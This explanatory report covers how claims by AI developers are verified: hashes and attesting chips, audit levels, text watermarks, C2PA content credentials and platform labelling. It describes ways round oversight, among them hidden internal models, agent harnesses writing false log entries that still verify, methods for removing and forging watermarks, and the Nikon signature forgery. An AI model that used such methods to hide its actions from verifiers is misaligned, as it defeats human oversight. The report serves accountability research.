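# Verification Built In by AI Developers and Inspection Imposed from Outside

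## What is verified, and who holds the instruments

Companies that develop advanced AI make many claims about their own systems, such as that a model passed a safety test, that a person approves what an automated agent sends, or that staff log every action. Customers, regulators and other governments rely on these claims but mostly cannot see inside the company. Verification means checking the claims, and it takes two broad forms. In *built-in verification*, the developer or one of its suppliers installs something that produces evidence, such as a hidden pattern in generated text or a chip that signs a report of the software it is running. In *external inspection*, people who do not answer to the developer examine the system, either because the company invited them or because the law gives them access. Neither is far advanced. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier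 AI Auditing* that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains, and that most outside assessors still work from public information and public products.

Suppose a developer announces three things: its model passed a specific safety test, such as whether it can break into a company's network; the model it sells is the one it tested; and the developer runs no stronger, untested model in-house. Any one of these claims could be false even if the other two are true.

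### Three claims in one announcement

The *identity* claim is that the model customers now use is the one the testers examined. A model is defined mostly by its *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how it turns an input into an output. Copying the weights copies the model, and training it for another week produces a different one. When AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 would sabotage safety research, it used copies from before the launch. Such a test can't show what the developer did to the weights afterwards. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers also keep "helpful-only" variants without the usual safety filters. The identity claim therefore has to cover the filters and surrounding software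 as well as the weights.

The *result* claim is that the model passed. It can mislead without a single invented number: a developer might run the test ten times and publish the best run, or leave out the tools that would have made the model more dangerous. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation, or reveals whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. (Whether the test measures the danger at all is a further problem, and verification does not solve it.)

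The *completeness* claim is that the company hides nothing, which here means that it has no stronger, untested model in-house. Developers routinely use their best models internally before anyone outside can. According to Delaney and colleagues, GPT-4 spent roughly six months in internal use, and an early version of Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that by November their staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Outsiders sometimes learn of such a model through its output. Mills gives the example of a mathematician at Anthropic who proved the Riemann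 hypothesis with the help of an unreleased research version of Claude.

Work on verification takes its names for the two sides from computer security. The *prover* is the party that makes the claim, usually the developer or, under a treaty, a state. The *verifier* is whoever checks it, such as a regulator, an auditor, a treaty body or a member of the public. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the prover first makes a declaration and the verifier then checks it for correctness and completeness. Both terms are familiar from nuclear safeguards, where the IAEA (2013) described verifying them as its right and its obligation. *Correctness* means that what the prover declared is true. Identity and result are matters of correctness. *Completeness* means that the prover declared everything it had to declare, so a declaration can be true but incomplete.

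Baker and colleagues divide the problem further, into four places where a prover could cheat. It could misdescribe its declared work. It could describe that work honestly and hope nobody notices that it breaks a rule. It could do undeclared work in a data centre the verifier knows about, or in one the verifier doesn't. If the verifier would catch a violation in these places with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄, a prover who wants to get away with something picks the lowest, so the chance of detection for the whole arrangement is roughly

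min(p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄).

If the first three places each score 95% and hidden data centres score 5%, the arrangement as a whole scores about 5%. The formula is only approximate, since a prover could spread small violations over several places, but it shows why stronger proof of the identity claim may add very little overall.

The completeness claim, "We run no stronger untested model," also needs to be more precise before anyone can check it. It doesn't define how strength is measured, or whether a model counts as one the company runs if it is still in training or if five researchers tried it for an afternoon. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) calls a claim auditable only when it specifies a policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it (with the name of whoever writes each one), and a rule for deciding whether those records support the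 claim, contradict it, or leave it undecidable. The completeness claim currently specifies none of these.

### What a sealed record can leave out

Much built-in verification relies on two cryptographic tools. A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint, and with a sound hash function nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. A *digital signature* is a code that the holder of a secret key computes from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key signed exactly that message.

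With these tools, a developer can provide strong but not conclusive evidence for the identity claim. On the day of the test, the testers hash the weights and sign the hash. Later, the chips in the data centre sign a report containing the hash of the weights they have loaded. If the two hashes match and the chips are sound, those chips are running the weights that the testers hashed. The developer can support the result claim in the same way if the testers sign the score together with the hash.

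If the developer also runs a stronger, untested model in a second data centre, every hash will still match and every signature will still verify, because the hidden model played no part in producing them.

Zhao proves this point for the logs of AI agents, programs in which a model takes actions such as sending emails. Two possible histories can leave the verifier with identical records even though the claim holds in one and, in the other, the prover did something forbidden and left it out. A rule that never gives a wrong verdict must then return "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. Signatures and *hash chains*, in which each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, don't help, since an omitted action has no entry to sign or chain. The proof assumes that the prover may omit actions but never invents them,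 and that independent writers record accurately. The reasoning also applies to a hidden model, because it depends only on the independent evidence looking the same either way.

The developer's announcement is much easier to disprove than to confirm. One authenticated record of the stronger model in use would disprove it, if the verifier could also show that nobody had tested that model. But no number of clean records from the public service would support the claim of completeness.

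In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain would expose false records written by a *harness*, the code that runs an AI agent and also records what it did. They added the chain to the record kept by the harness of aider, a coding tool, then made the harness omit a reply from the model in 14 runs and insert a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The chain verified in all 28. The insertions are more worrying than the omissions, because they show that a hash chain doesn't by itself establish even that the contents of a record are correct, only that nobody changed them after the harness wrote them. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (2026) also distinguishes integrity, which cryptography can guarantee, from truthfulness, which needs outside validation. Built-in evidence is therefore good support for correctness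 when a component that the developer can't steer takes the measurement, and weaker support when the developer's own software does.

Dai and colleagues' test environment kept its own ledger of the traffic between harness and model, and this second record did expose alterations. Comparing it with the harness's record in both directions caught 64 of 66 alterations in one set of runs and raised no alarm on any of 84 clean records.

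Checking a whole company requires a second record made at a point that hidden work cannot avoid. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes the edge of the data centre. The verifier hashes and timestamps all traffic going in and out, and the prover must later show, on request, that its declared work accounts for that traffic. This could expose a secret model in a known data centre, but the proposal does not cover undeclared data centres. For those, Baker and colleagues would track AI chips. They reason that electricity has too many other uses to be tracked instead, and that stored code and data take up too little space to find.

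Human inspectors can check completeness only if they have extensive access. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors typically get a few weeks of access to the model through the company's programming interface and take the company's statements largely at face value. At the next level they spend months, re-run a sample of the internal tests, and use statistical signatures to check that the deployed model is the audited one. They can then verify the model's identity and the results of the tests they sample. But auditors at both levels would miss undisclosed training runs and "shadow" systems, much as a signed log would, because they see only what the company chooses to show them. They could expect to find a major hidden run only at the third level, with years of access to all models and an adequate account of the company's computing. Brundage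 and colleagues guessed in January 2026 that this level might be ready in early 2027 if serious investment began soon.

### A scale of control

The division between built-in and external is therefore a limited guide to how much a piece of evidence is worth. Bogen (2025), in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, instead places assessments on a scale of independence, from the team that built the model, through contractors with limits on what they may share, to adversarial outsiders with no contract. These outsiders have more freedom but less access, and may be unable to check that the data they receive are accurate. NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), a US government document, makes a related distinction between "black box" audits, which outsiders carry out without the company's help, and cooperative "white box" audits with substantial access to models and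 processes.

But an independent assessor may still depend on somebody else's instrument, so it also matters who makes the instrument, who operates it, and who can switch it off or refuse entry. The table gives the usual arrangement for each instrument, ordered roughly from the most developer control to the least.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Who operates it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
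| Watermark (hidden pattern in generated content) | Developer | Developer | Developer, by leaving it out |
| Log | Developer | Developer | Developer, by not writing the entry |
| Attesting chip (signs a report of its software) | Chip vendor | Developer or cloud company | Developer, by using other chips |
| Audit interface (a connection for outside queries) | Developer | Outsider sends queries, developer's servers answer | Developer, by closing the connection |
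| Invited evaluator | Evaluator, who brings the tests | Evaluator, with the access the developer grants | Developer, by withdrawing the invitation |
| Statutory inspector | Public agency | Public agency | Court or legislature; developer only by defying the law |

These positions can change. For example, the hardware vendor usually decides which system software a chip will accept, but Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to give the verifier that authority. This would move the attesting chip well down the table without changing what it measures.

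AISI is a government body with its own staff and tests, but in September 2026 it still could not count on access to new models. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), this was the first time the company had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico's sources, reported that the White House had asked both companies to hold new models back from the British testers until US authorities had tested them. An evaluator that works by invitation can thus lose access through a decision by the developer's home government, regardless of what the developer wants.

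### Robustness, trust and incentives

How good an instrument is is a separate question from who controls it, and there are three tests for it. *Robustness* is whether someone can defeat the instrument, and how much effort and money that would take. *Trust* concerns whom the verifier must ultimately believe. Every chain of checks ends in a *root of trust*, a key or component that the verifier accepts without a further check. *Incentives* concern who gains from running the instrument honestly, and who would gain from letting it lapse.

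The attesting chip shows how the answers can differ. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there were reasons to expect existing versions of the technology to be hackable, so a signed report may be robust enough for a customer but not for a rival state. The evidence also depends on trusting the vendor, which is reasonable if the verifier is worried only about a dishonest developer, but not if it also distrusts the vendor or the vendor's government.

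A developer's incentives depend on which claim is being verified. It has commercial reasons to prove the identity claim, because customers want the model they are paying for, but fewer reasons to open up its in-house work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that automating scarce expertise, including AI research, gives companies an advantage too valuable to forgo, and that they have strong incentives to use their most capable systems internally for work too strategic or too risky to expose. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that openness can earn a company the trust of governments and the public, and a reputation for being best in class. It also acknowledges that details of internal use could expose proprietary workflows to competitors, or help adversaries and misaligned models evade safeguards. California's SB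 53 and New York's RAISE Act now require large developers to report on the risks of internal use, which makes it harder for them to stay silent. But developers still write the reports themselves, and Delaney and colleagues find that the two laws leave them significant discretion over what to include.

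## Watermarks in AI-generated text and images

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a detector recognise a model's output. It supports the claim that a particular text or picture came at least partly from a particular company's system, which is narrower than the three claims in the developer's announcement. The methods are mostly public, so outsiders can work out how strong the evidence is and what destroys the watermark.

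### Counting green words

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a scheme that shows the principle clearly. A language model writes one *token* at a time (a word or a piece of a word), and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The higher the score, the likelier the token. The watermark comes in between the scoring and the choice:

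1. A program combines the previous token with a key and uses the result to start a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ of the tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
3. The program adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token.
4. The model draws its next token from the adjusted probabilities, and the program makes a new split for the token after that.

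The bonus makes the model more likely to choose a green word when many words would fit. After "Barack", however, "Obama" is so much more likely than any other word that the bonus makes no difference, and much of a line of computer code is just as predictable.

Detection doesn't require the model. Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists for each position and count the green tokens. A writer who knows nothing of the lists will land on green about γ of the time, so for a text of T tokens, g of them green, the test is

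z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

This is the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds the count expected by chance. If 140 of 200 tokens are green and γ = 0.5, the expected count is 100 and the standard deviation is √50, or about 7.1, so z is about 5.7. Kirchenbauer and colleagues declare a text watermarked when z is above 4, which should happen with unmarked text about 3 times in 100,000. When they generated roughly 500 passages of 200 tokens from news prompts, the average passage had about 160 green tokens and the detector caught 98.4% of them. Most of the passages it missed were predictable, typically ones in which the model reproduced memorised text.

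Suppose someone replaces the second half of the 140-green passage with ordinary text. The remaining half contributes about 70 green tokens and the new half about 50, so g falls to 120 and z to about 2.8, which is too low for the detector to flag. But ordinary text scores that high only about once in 400 passages, so a detector set to allow 1% false alarms would still flag it. Longer passages are also easier to detect. The same half-and-half mixture at 400 tokens has a z of exactly 4.

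Scattered edits do more damage than replacing one block, because each token's colour depends on what came before it. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, give a formula for an editor who swaps each token independently with probability s and doesn't know the key. If each split depends on the h preceding tokens, the share of the signal that survives is

(1 − s)^(h+1).

In the green-list scheme above, h is 1. Swapping half the tokens at random therefore leaves a quarter of the original surplus of 40, reducing g to about 110 and z to 1.4. If h were 4, only one thirty-second of the surplus would remain. Designers accept some of this fragility because a fixed split would be easier to reverse-engineer.

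### What the large providers use

The green list changes the model's probabilities, which can make the text slightly worse. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, in use in Gemini since 2024, uses a tournament instead. In the simplest version, the program draws two candidate tokens from the model's unaltered distribution. It uses the key and the preceding tokens (usually four) to assign a 0 or a 1 to every token in the vocabulary. A candidate with a 1 beats a candidate with a 0, and a coin toss settles ties. The full version adds more candidates and rounds. To detect the mark, a program with the key averages these numbers over the text. The average should be about one half for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

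How far the average rises above 1/2 depends on how much choice the model had. Delbianco and colleagues give the expected first-round average as 1/2 + (1 − C)/4, where C is the chance that two draws from the model's distribution produce the same token. If two words are equally likely and no others are possible, C is 0.5 and the average rises to 0.625. If only one word is possible, C is 1 and the average stays at 1/2, so there is no signal.

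Google tested the watermark on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) reports that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference between marked and unmarked text. The test adds less than its size suggests. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) points out that Google ran it alone, published only aggregate results, and used a configuration that leaves the quality of any single response unchanged by construction.

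Nemecek and colleagues tested how reliably such a subtle watermark can be detected by running the public SynthID-Text code on two freely downloadable models, with the detector set to a 1% false alarm rate. The detector found the watermark in 39% of prose passages at 200 tokens and in 56% to 59% at 400. On code it did barely better than chance, and more than a quarter of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark. These results may understate what the companies can do, because the experiment detected watermarks with a simple average, while Google's released code also includes a trained detector.

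Anthropic has used a version of SynthID-Text in all Claude models launched since 2 August 2026, when EU marking rules took effect. OpenAI followed in October with its own method, textGrain. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) describes it as a cross between the green list and an earlier scheme that leaves the model's probabilities intact. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) gives OpenAI's detection rates for psychology texts as about 80% at 200 tokens and 95% at 400, with 1% false alarms. For mathematics, the company said only that the rates were "substantially lower".

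Pictures have much more room for a hidden signal than paragraphs. SynthID for images makes imperceptible changes to the pixels, so the mark can survive a screenshot, which would discard a label stored alongside the picture. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, cites a 2025 DeepMind paper in which a variant for partner companies kept a 99.72% detection rate under the worst of the tested transformations, with 0.1% false alarms. The next best method detected 83.37%. This is the developer's own benchmark, but the detection rate is far higher than any of the text figures. *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Google put the number of marked items above 180 billion.

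### Can anyone remove the mark?

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that an attacker with two tools can remove any watermark that leaves quality intact, without knowing its key. One tool judges whether an altered version is still as good as the original. The other makes small random changes, a fair share of which do no harm. The attacker keeps the harmless changes and repeats the process until the text is close to a random pick from all the good answers to the same prompt. A detector with few false alarms must treat nearly all of those answers as unmarked, so it will very probably treat the altered text as unmarked too.

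The argument requires a reliable judge and random changes that can reach most of the good answers rather than staying close to the original. Delbianco and colleagues stress that the theorem rules out a universal guarantee but doesn't make every deployed watermark useless. Designers can still prove resistance to particular kinds of editing, such as a limited number of word swaps, and a mark that a determined attacker can strip will still catch people who paste a model's answer unchanged. The theorem also covers only removal. A mark that is easy to remove could still be hard to fake, in which case finding one would be good evidence even though not finding one would be poor evidence.

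Ordinary editing can remove a text watermark without the theorem's methods. In OpenAI's own tests, according to the Korean report 정 (2026), *"AI가 쓴 글 식별한다"⋯오픈AI, EU 규제 맞춰 워터마크 도입*, the detector caught 92% of 400-token passages. It caught 66% when a tenth of the words were swapped for synonyms and 17% when a quarter were. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove Claude's mark completely but that a full rewrite will. In a simulation of a tournament watermark, Delbianco and colleagues found that counting the surviving tokens, the obvious way to estimate how much editing a mark can take, overstates that amount by a factor of nearly two. A real detector can't tell which tokens survived, so it has to average them in with the noise.

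However, some claims that watermarks are easy to remove are doubtful. Within a week of Anthropic's announcement, a tool that supposedly removed Claude's watermark had more than ten thousand endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub, but according to Nemecek and colleagues, nobody had published evidence that it worked.

### Forgery, and who may hold the detector

The simplest way a watermark can mislead is by appearing, without any forgery, on text whose content came from a person. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a press office that drafts a release and has Claude tidy or translate it. Claude chooses every word of a translation, so the translation carries a full-strength mark even though a person decided everything it says. Anthropic accepts that the mark can't distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this".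 A positive result is therefore evidence that the model was involved, but weak evidence about who is responsible for the content.

A forger tries to put the watermark on text the model did not produce, perhaps to blame the model's developer for something embarrassing. Researchers have studied this since at least 2024 as *watermark stealing*, in which an attacker infers enough of the hidden rule from a model's outputs to imitate or erase the watermark. Nemecek and colleagues report that in September 2026 no public tool could test the deployed detectors for Claude or Gemini text, so no one outside the companies knows how often such forgeries would fool those detectors.

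An attacker with free use of a detector can keep editing a marked text until the detector no longer responds, or a human text until it does. Withholding the detector prevents this, but then everyone else has to take the provider's word for the result. Kirchenbauer and colleagues noted in 2023 that a detector could be public or private, and the companies have since chosen differently for different media. Google opened a detector for images, video and audio to the public in October 2026. It covers marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao, with daily limits and a ban on bulk checking by software. For text, Anthropic restricts its detector to selected users, and OpenAI decides case by case on applications from researchers and expert organisations. OpenAI's stated reason is the risk of missed watermarks and false alarms, which is a separate worry from helping attackers.

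The private arrangement makes the provider's key the root of trust. Nemecek and colleagues observe that the provider will also calibrate the detector, decide who may use it and settle disputes, so a student wrongly accused of using Claude could contest the finding only through Anthropic's tooling. They also raise a privacy problem. Anthropic says its watermark can't be traced to a user, but a company that secretly gave each customer a different key could trace a text by trying the keys in turn, and no outside test would reveal the difference.

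Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to check whether Claude's text is watermarked without having the key. The test relies on a tournament watermark's preferences depending on the preceding tokens. Desyatirikov asked the model to write a sentence containing a number and end it with one of four words, using ten openings and nine numbers. A marked model should lean towards certain words after certain numbers, whatever the opening. An existing version of this test found no watermark in ten configurations on Claude Fable, a model that Anthropic states is watermarked. The software may count a number copied from the prompt as already seen and therefore skip the mark exactly where the test looks for it.

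In a redesigned test, where the model had to assemble a forty-digit number itself, the share of Fable's most frequent word varied by 0.57 between numbers, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 for two Claude models that were unmarked at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and it refused some numbers much more often than others. This broke the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance, so the verdict was "inconclusive", as planned. Two months later, Anthropic listed the other two models as marked too. One of them, Sonnet 5, now varied by 0.47 on identical prompts, in a pattern that closely matched Fable's. The other, Haiku 4.5, still showed almost no variation. Meanwhile, an open model with no watermark had produced a variation of 0.59.

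Desyatirikov thinks a watermark is the most likely explanation for the pattern in Fable, and the change in Sonnet 5 is hard to explain without one. But even this careful audit, with thousands of queries per model, could not confirm from outside that a company had done what it publicly claimed. Confirming this would require the provider's detector.

Publicly detectable watermarks, which Nemecek and colleagues recommend considering, are a compromise between built-in verification and outside inspection. Anyone with a public key can check for the mark but can't forge it. The provider would no longer control the result, but anyone trying to remove the mark could test their attempts without limit.

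### Text that no mark reaches

SynthID-Text and the green list both act on the choice of the next token in the code that runs the model, so the mark is not in the weights. Anyone who downloads a model's published weights also runs that code and can leave the watermark out. Desyatirikov and Nemecek and colleagues both used this to compare the same weights with and without the mark. Researchers have also trained models whose weights produce a watermark without special code, but anyone who holds the weights can train them further, which may remove it. A person with something to hide can therefore avoid the mark, without having to remove it, by choosing a different model.

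Open models are only one reason why unmarked text may still come from AI. The text could also come from a provider with a different key or from a model released before marking began. It could be too short or too predictable for a mark to be detected, or somebody may have edited it. Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 AI-written passages of 200 tokens, half from a provider whose detector catches 80% at that length and half from models with no mark. The detector flags 400 and misses the other 600. The page for Google's public detector warns that unmarked images may also come from AI, and states that the tool "is not a general AI detector".

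Even a single provider's claim to mark its own output is hard to verify in full. Anthropic says it doesn't apply the watermark where only one exact word will do, and that code therefore carries less of it. This is reasonable, but it means one would expect an unmarked file of code from Claude whether Anthropic marks everything it sensibly can or has quietly switched the watermark off for code. Nemecek and colleagues found that no provider discloses whether it uses a cut-off for applying the watermark, where that cut-off lies, or how much of its output falls below it.

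### Why OpenAI held its watermark back

OpenAI had a text watermark long before it used one. Drawing on The Wall Street Journal, The Verge's *OpenAI won't watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* reported in August 2024 that the system and its detector had been ready for about a year and that the company was divided over releasing them. Some users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it included watermarks.

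OpenAI also gave reasons unrelated to revenue. According to Nemecek and colleagues, it worried that people could remove the mark, that even a low false alarm rate would produce many wrong accusations at scale, and that the burden would fall disproportionately on non-native speakers who rely on AI to help them write. The later measurements support the first worry. The second is also justified. At a 1% false alarm rate, a university that checked 10,000 honest essays would wrongly flag about 100. A stricter threshold would spare most of those students but miss more marked text. So the decision to withhold the watermark isn't proof that OpenAI put customers ahead of transparency.

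Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic presented worldwide text marking as something it wanted for its own sake. Once the law required marking, OpenAI announced textGrain in October 2026 for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU. It left the watermark off by default for customers who build on its models and said it was "not making text watermarking a global default at launch". The company described this as a way to learn from real use. Anthropic applied its mark worldwide, but explained that it didn't yet have a durable way to limit it by region.

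The business press also reported that Anthropic users cancelled their subscriptions in protest, which suggests that OpenAI's commercial fear had some basis. Many people who would benefit from a text watermark, such as teachers and editors, are not the customers whose text carries it. A provider that watermarks its text risks losing customers to one that doesn't. A rule that binds every provider in a market reduces that risk, but it does not affect open models, which anyone can run without a watermark.

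## Signed content records and the platforms that read them

A watermark holds little information, often only that a particular company's model was involved. A *signed content record* can list what device or program made a picture, when, and how somebody later changed it. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Microsoft, Google, Meta and Adobe. Its public name for the records is *Content Credentials*. The record usually sits beside the picture data in the same file, so anyone can delete it or read it without a secret key.

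### From the camera to the screen

A newspaper photographer's picture of a flooded street has a signed record only if the camera's maker built in support for the standard and the photographer switched it on. Most pictures online have no such record.

The camera's software writes what C2PA (2025) calls a *manifest*. It contains *assertions* (statements about the picture), a *claim* that ties them to the signer, and a signature over the whole. Two assertions are compulsory: a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and a hash of the picture. An image generator can write the same kind of manifest, with a code to show that AI made the picture. In either case the reader has to trust whoever wrote the software, because the format does not test whether an assertion is true. C2PA acknowledges that a successful check shows only that nobody has tampered with the record and that the signer is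 on a known list.

The hash binds the manifest to this particular picture and doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill. It stops matching if somebody paints out a car, but also if somebody only shrinks the picture.

The camera signs the manifest with a secret key. Certification authorities vouch for that key by issuing a *certificate*, and C2PA publishes a *trust list* of the authorities it accepts, much as web browsers do for websites. The roots of trust are therefore this list and the camera. If an authority certifies a badly designed camera, false records will pass every check. To prevent this, C2PA started a conformance programme in 2025, with security levels that authorities write into the certificates. However, Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) described an initial phase in which makers would simply assert that they met the requirements, because audits were complex and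 C2PA wanted to launch quickly.

Next, the newspaper's picture desk crops the photograph. An editing program that supports the standard writes a new manifest, lists the crop, and attaches the camera's manifest as an *ingredient*. The program has to check the camera's manifest then, because readers won't receive the uncropped picture they would need to check it themselves. C2PA's specification lets editors remove sensitive assertions, such as ones that could identify a source, but not the list of actions or the hash. If the picture desk's program doesn't support the standard, the original hash will no longer match the picture. The newspaper can fix this by signing the finished picture, but it then vouches for the crop as well.

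The newspaper posts the picture on a social media platform, which will probably resize it. To keep a valid record, the platform would have to sign a new manifest for the resized copy. As a fallback, the newspaper can store the manifest online and hide the manifest's reference number in the picture as a watermark. It can also rely on a *perceptual fingerprint*, a code computed from the picture that stays the same when the picture changes slightly. Both methods require someone to run the online store, and the platform or the reader's software to check it.

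Finally, the platform has to display the record, and the reader has to notice it. If capture, signing, editing, upload and display each work 90% of the time, independently of one another, a usable record reaches the reader about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

### A valid signature on a false picture

When one of these steps fails, the reader usually sees no record. A valid record with false contents is more harmful, and someone produced one with a new Nikon feature about a week after its release.

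Nikon (2025) announced its Authenticity Service for the Z6III camera on 27 August 2025. On 3 September, Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025) published a report from a reader, Adam Horshack, who had found a way around it. Videomaker's *Nikon announces temporary suspension of its Authenticity Service* describes the test. Horshack used two Z6IIIs, only one of which could sign pictures. With the other, Horshack photographed a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!", then moved the memory card to the signing camera, which could lay a new exposure over a picture already on the card. Horshack took the new exposure with the lens cap on, so it left the picture unchanged. The camera signed the combined picture, and the online checker of the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that promotes the C2PA standard, accepted it as genuine.

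RedShark News' *Nikon suspends C2PA on Z6 III* reports that Nikon's notice suspending the service gave no reason. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the suspension only prevented new users from installing certificates. Horshack's camera already had one. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* gives Horshack's account of writing a program that could pack any digital image into Nikon's raw file format. Horshack used it to obtain a valid signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane.

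Nikon confirmed that it would revoke every certificate issued to date, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. But heise online's *Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle* reported that Horshack had shown that other checking sites still accepted the forged pictures. Revocation only works if a checker looks it up, and the standard gives checkers a reason to skip that step. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* explains that a trusted time-stamp lets a checker confirm that a signature was made while the certificate was valid, even if the issuer has since revoked it. This protects honest photographers' archives, but it could also protect a forgery signed before the revocation.

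Horshack faked Content Credentials without breaking any cryptographic standards, although C2PA's *FAQs* state that doing so "would require breaking current cryptographic standards". The hash matched and the signature was genuine, but the picture had not come through the camera's lens. Dai and colleagues' false log entries exploited the same weakness.

Young, Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) concluded in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that a conventional offline camera can't provide high-confidence records. They recommend secure enclaves, protected areas of the hardware that keep the signing key and program away from the device's owner. Protecting the key wouldn't have stopped Horshack, who never needed to extract it. The team also says a secure design must control what goes into the enclave, which would have mattered in Horshack's case.

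### What platforms do with the record

For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post reporters made a video in October 2025 with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. They confirmed that the file contained a record with the words "Created using Generative AI" and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the record. Only YouTube labeled the video, with the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to click to see. One video per platform is a small sample, but several of the platforms belong to Google, Meta and Microsoft, which all sat on C2PA's steering committee.

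Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test the same month. It published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or about a third. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the main figures behind C2PA, acknowledged that many platforms read the records but sometimes use them only internally.

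Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of what they received, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved. Labelling rates depended heavily on the generator. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, a summary by a standards body for the news industry, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything that came from OpenAI's models. Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to its own AI images. Platforms can therefore label reliably when the generator marks its output, so technical difficulty is a poor excuse for the remaining gaps.

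Some files have no record even before anyone uploads them. In The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*, a reporter found that Sora's download button kept the record but that right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without it. *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, a forum post, describes tests in which Sora videos had a record only if the user downloaded them without the visible watermark, although OpenAI stated that all Sora videos had a record. The Post also noted that the version of Sora for software developers added neither the record nor the visible watermark.

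C2PA acknowledged in a September 2025 white paper that platforms without support for the standard routinely remove or corrupt records, but it named no platform and gave no failure rate. Outsiders could supply both because they had made the test files themselves and knew the correct labels. They also needed no secret key to check whether the record was still there, an advantage that Desyatirikov's audit of Claude's watermark did not have.

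Each participating company sees mainly its own step. OpenAI can confirm that a video left its servers with a record, and a platform can count the labels it applied, but neither can work out from this how many marked files went unlabelled. C2PA (2026) announced in February that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials. That figure measures participation, and we can infer little from it about how often a reader sees a label. A platform could easily run Indicator's test on itself, but it would gain little from publishing a bad result.

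Test files show only how a platform treats output from the tools the tester chose, so they can't show what share of all the AI content on the platform has a label.

### Adding watermarks and fingerprints

Because signed records are so easy to remove, an obvious remedy is to combine them with something harder to remove. Young and colleagues examined what happens when a company signs a picture in a secure data centre, watermarks it, computes its perceptual fingerprint, and links all three in its databases. They found 60 possible combinations of results, of which only 20 justified high confidence. In all 20, either the manifest is still attached and passes every check, or the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the picture.

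A watermark without a manifest doesn't qualify, because a robust watermark survives edits and so can't show that a picture is unaltered. Fingerprints don't qualify either, since unrelated pictures can occasionally share one. The team would reserve fingerprints for investigators who check each match by hand.

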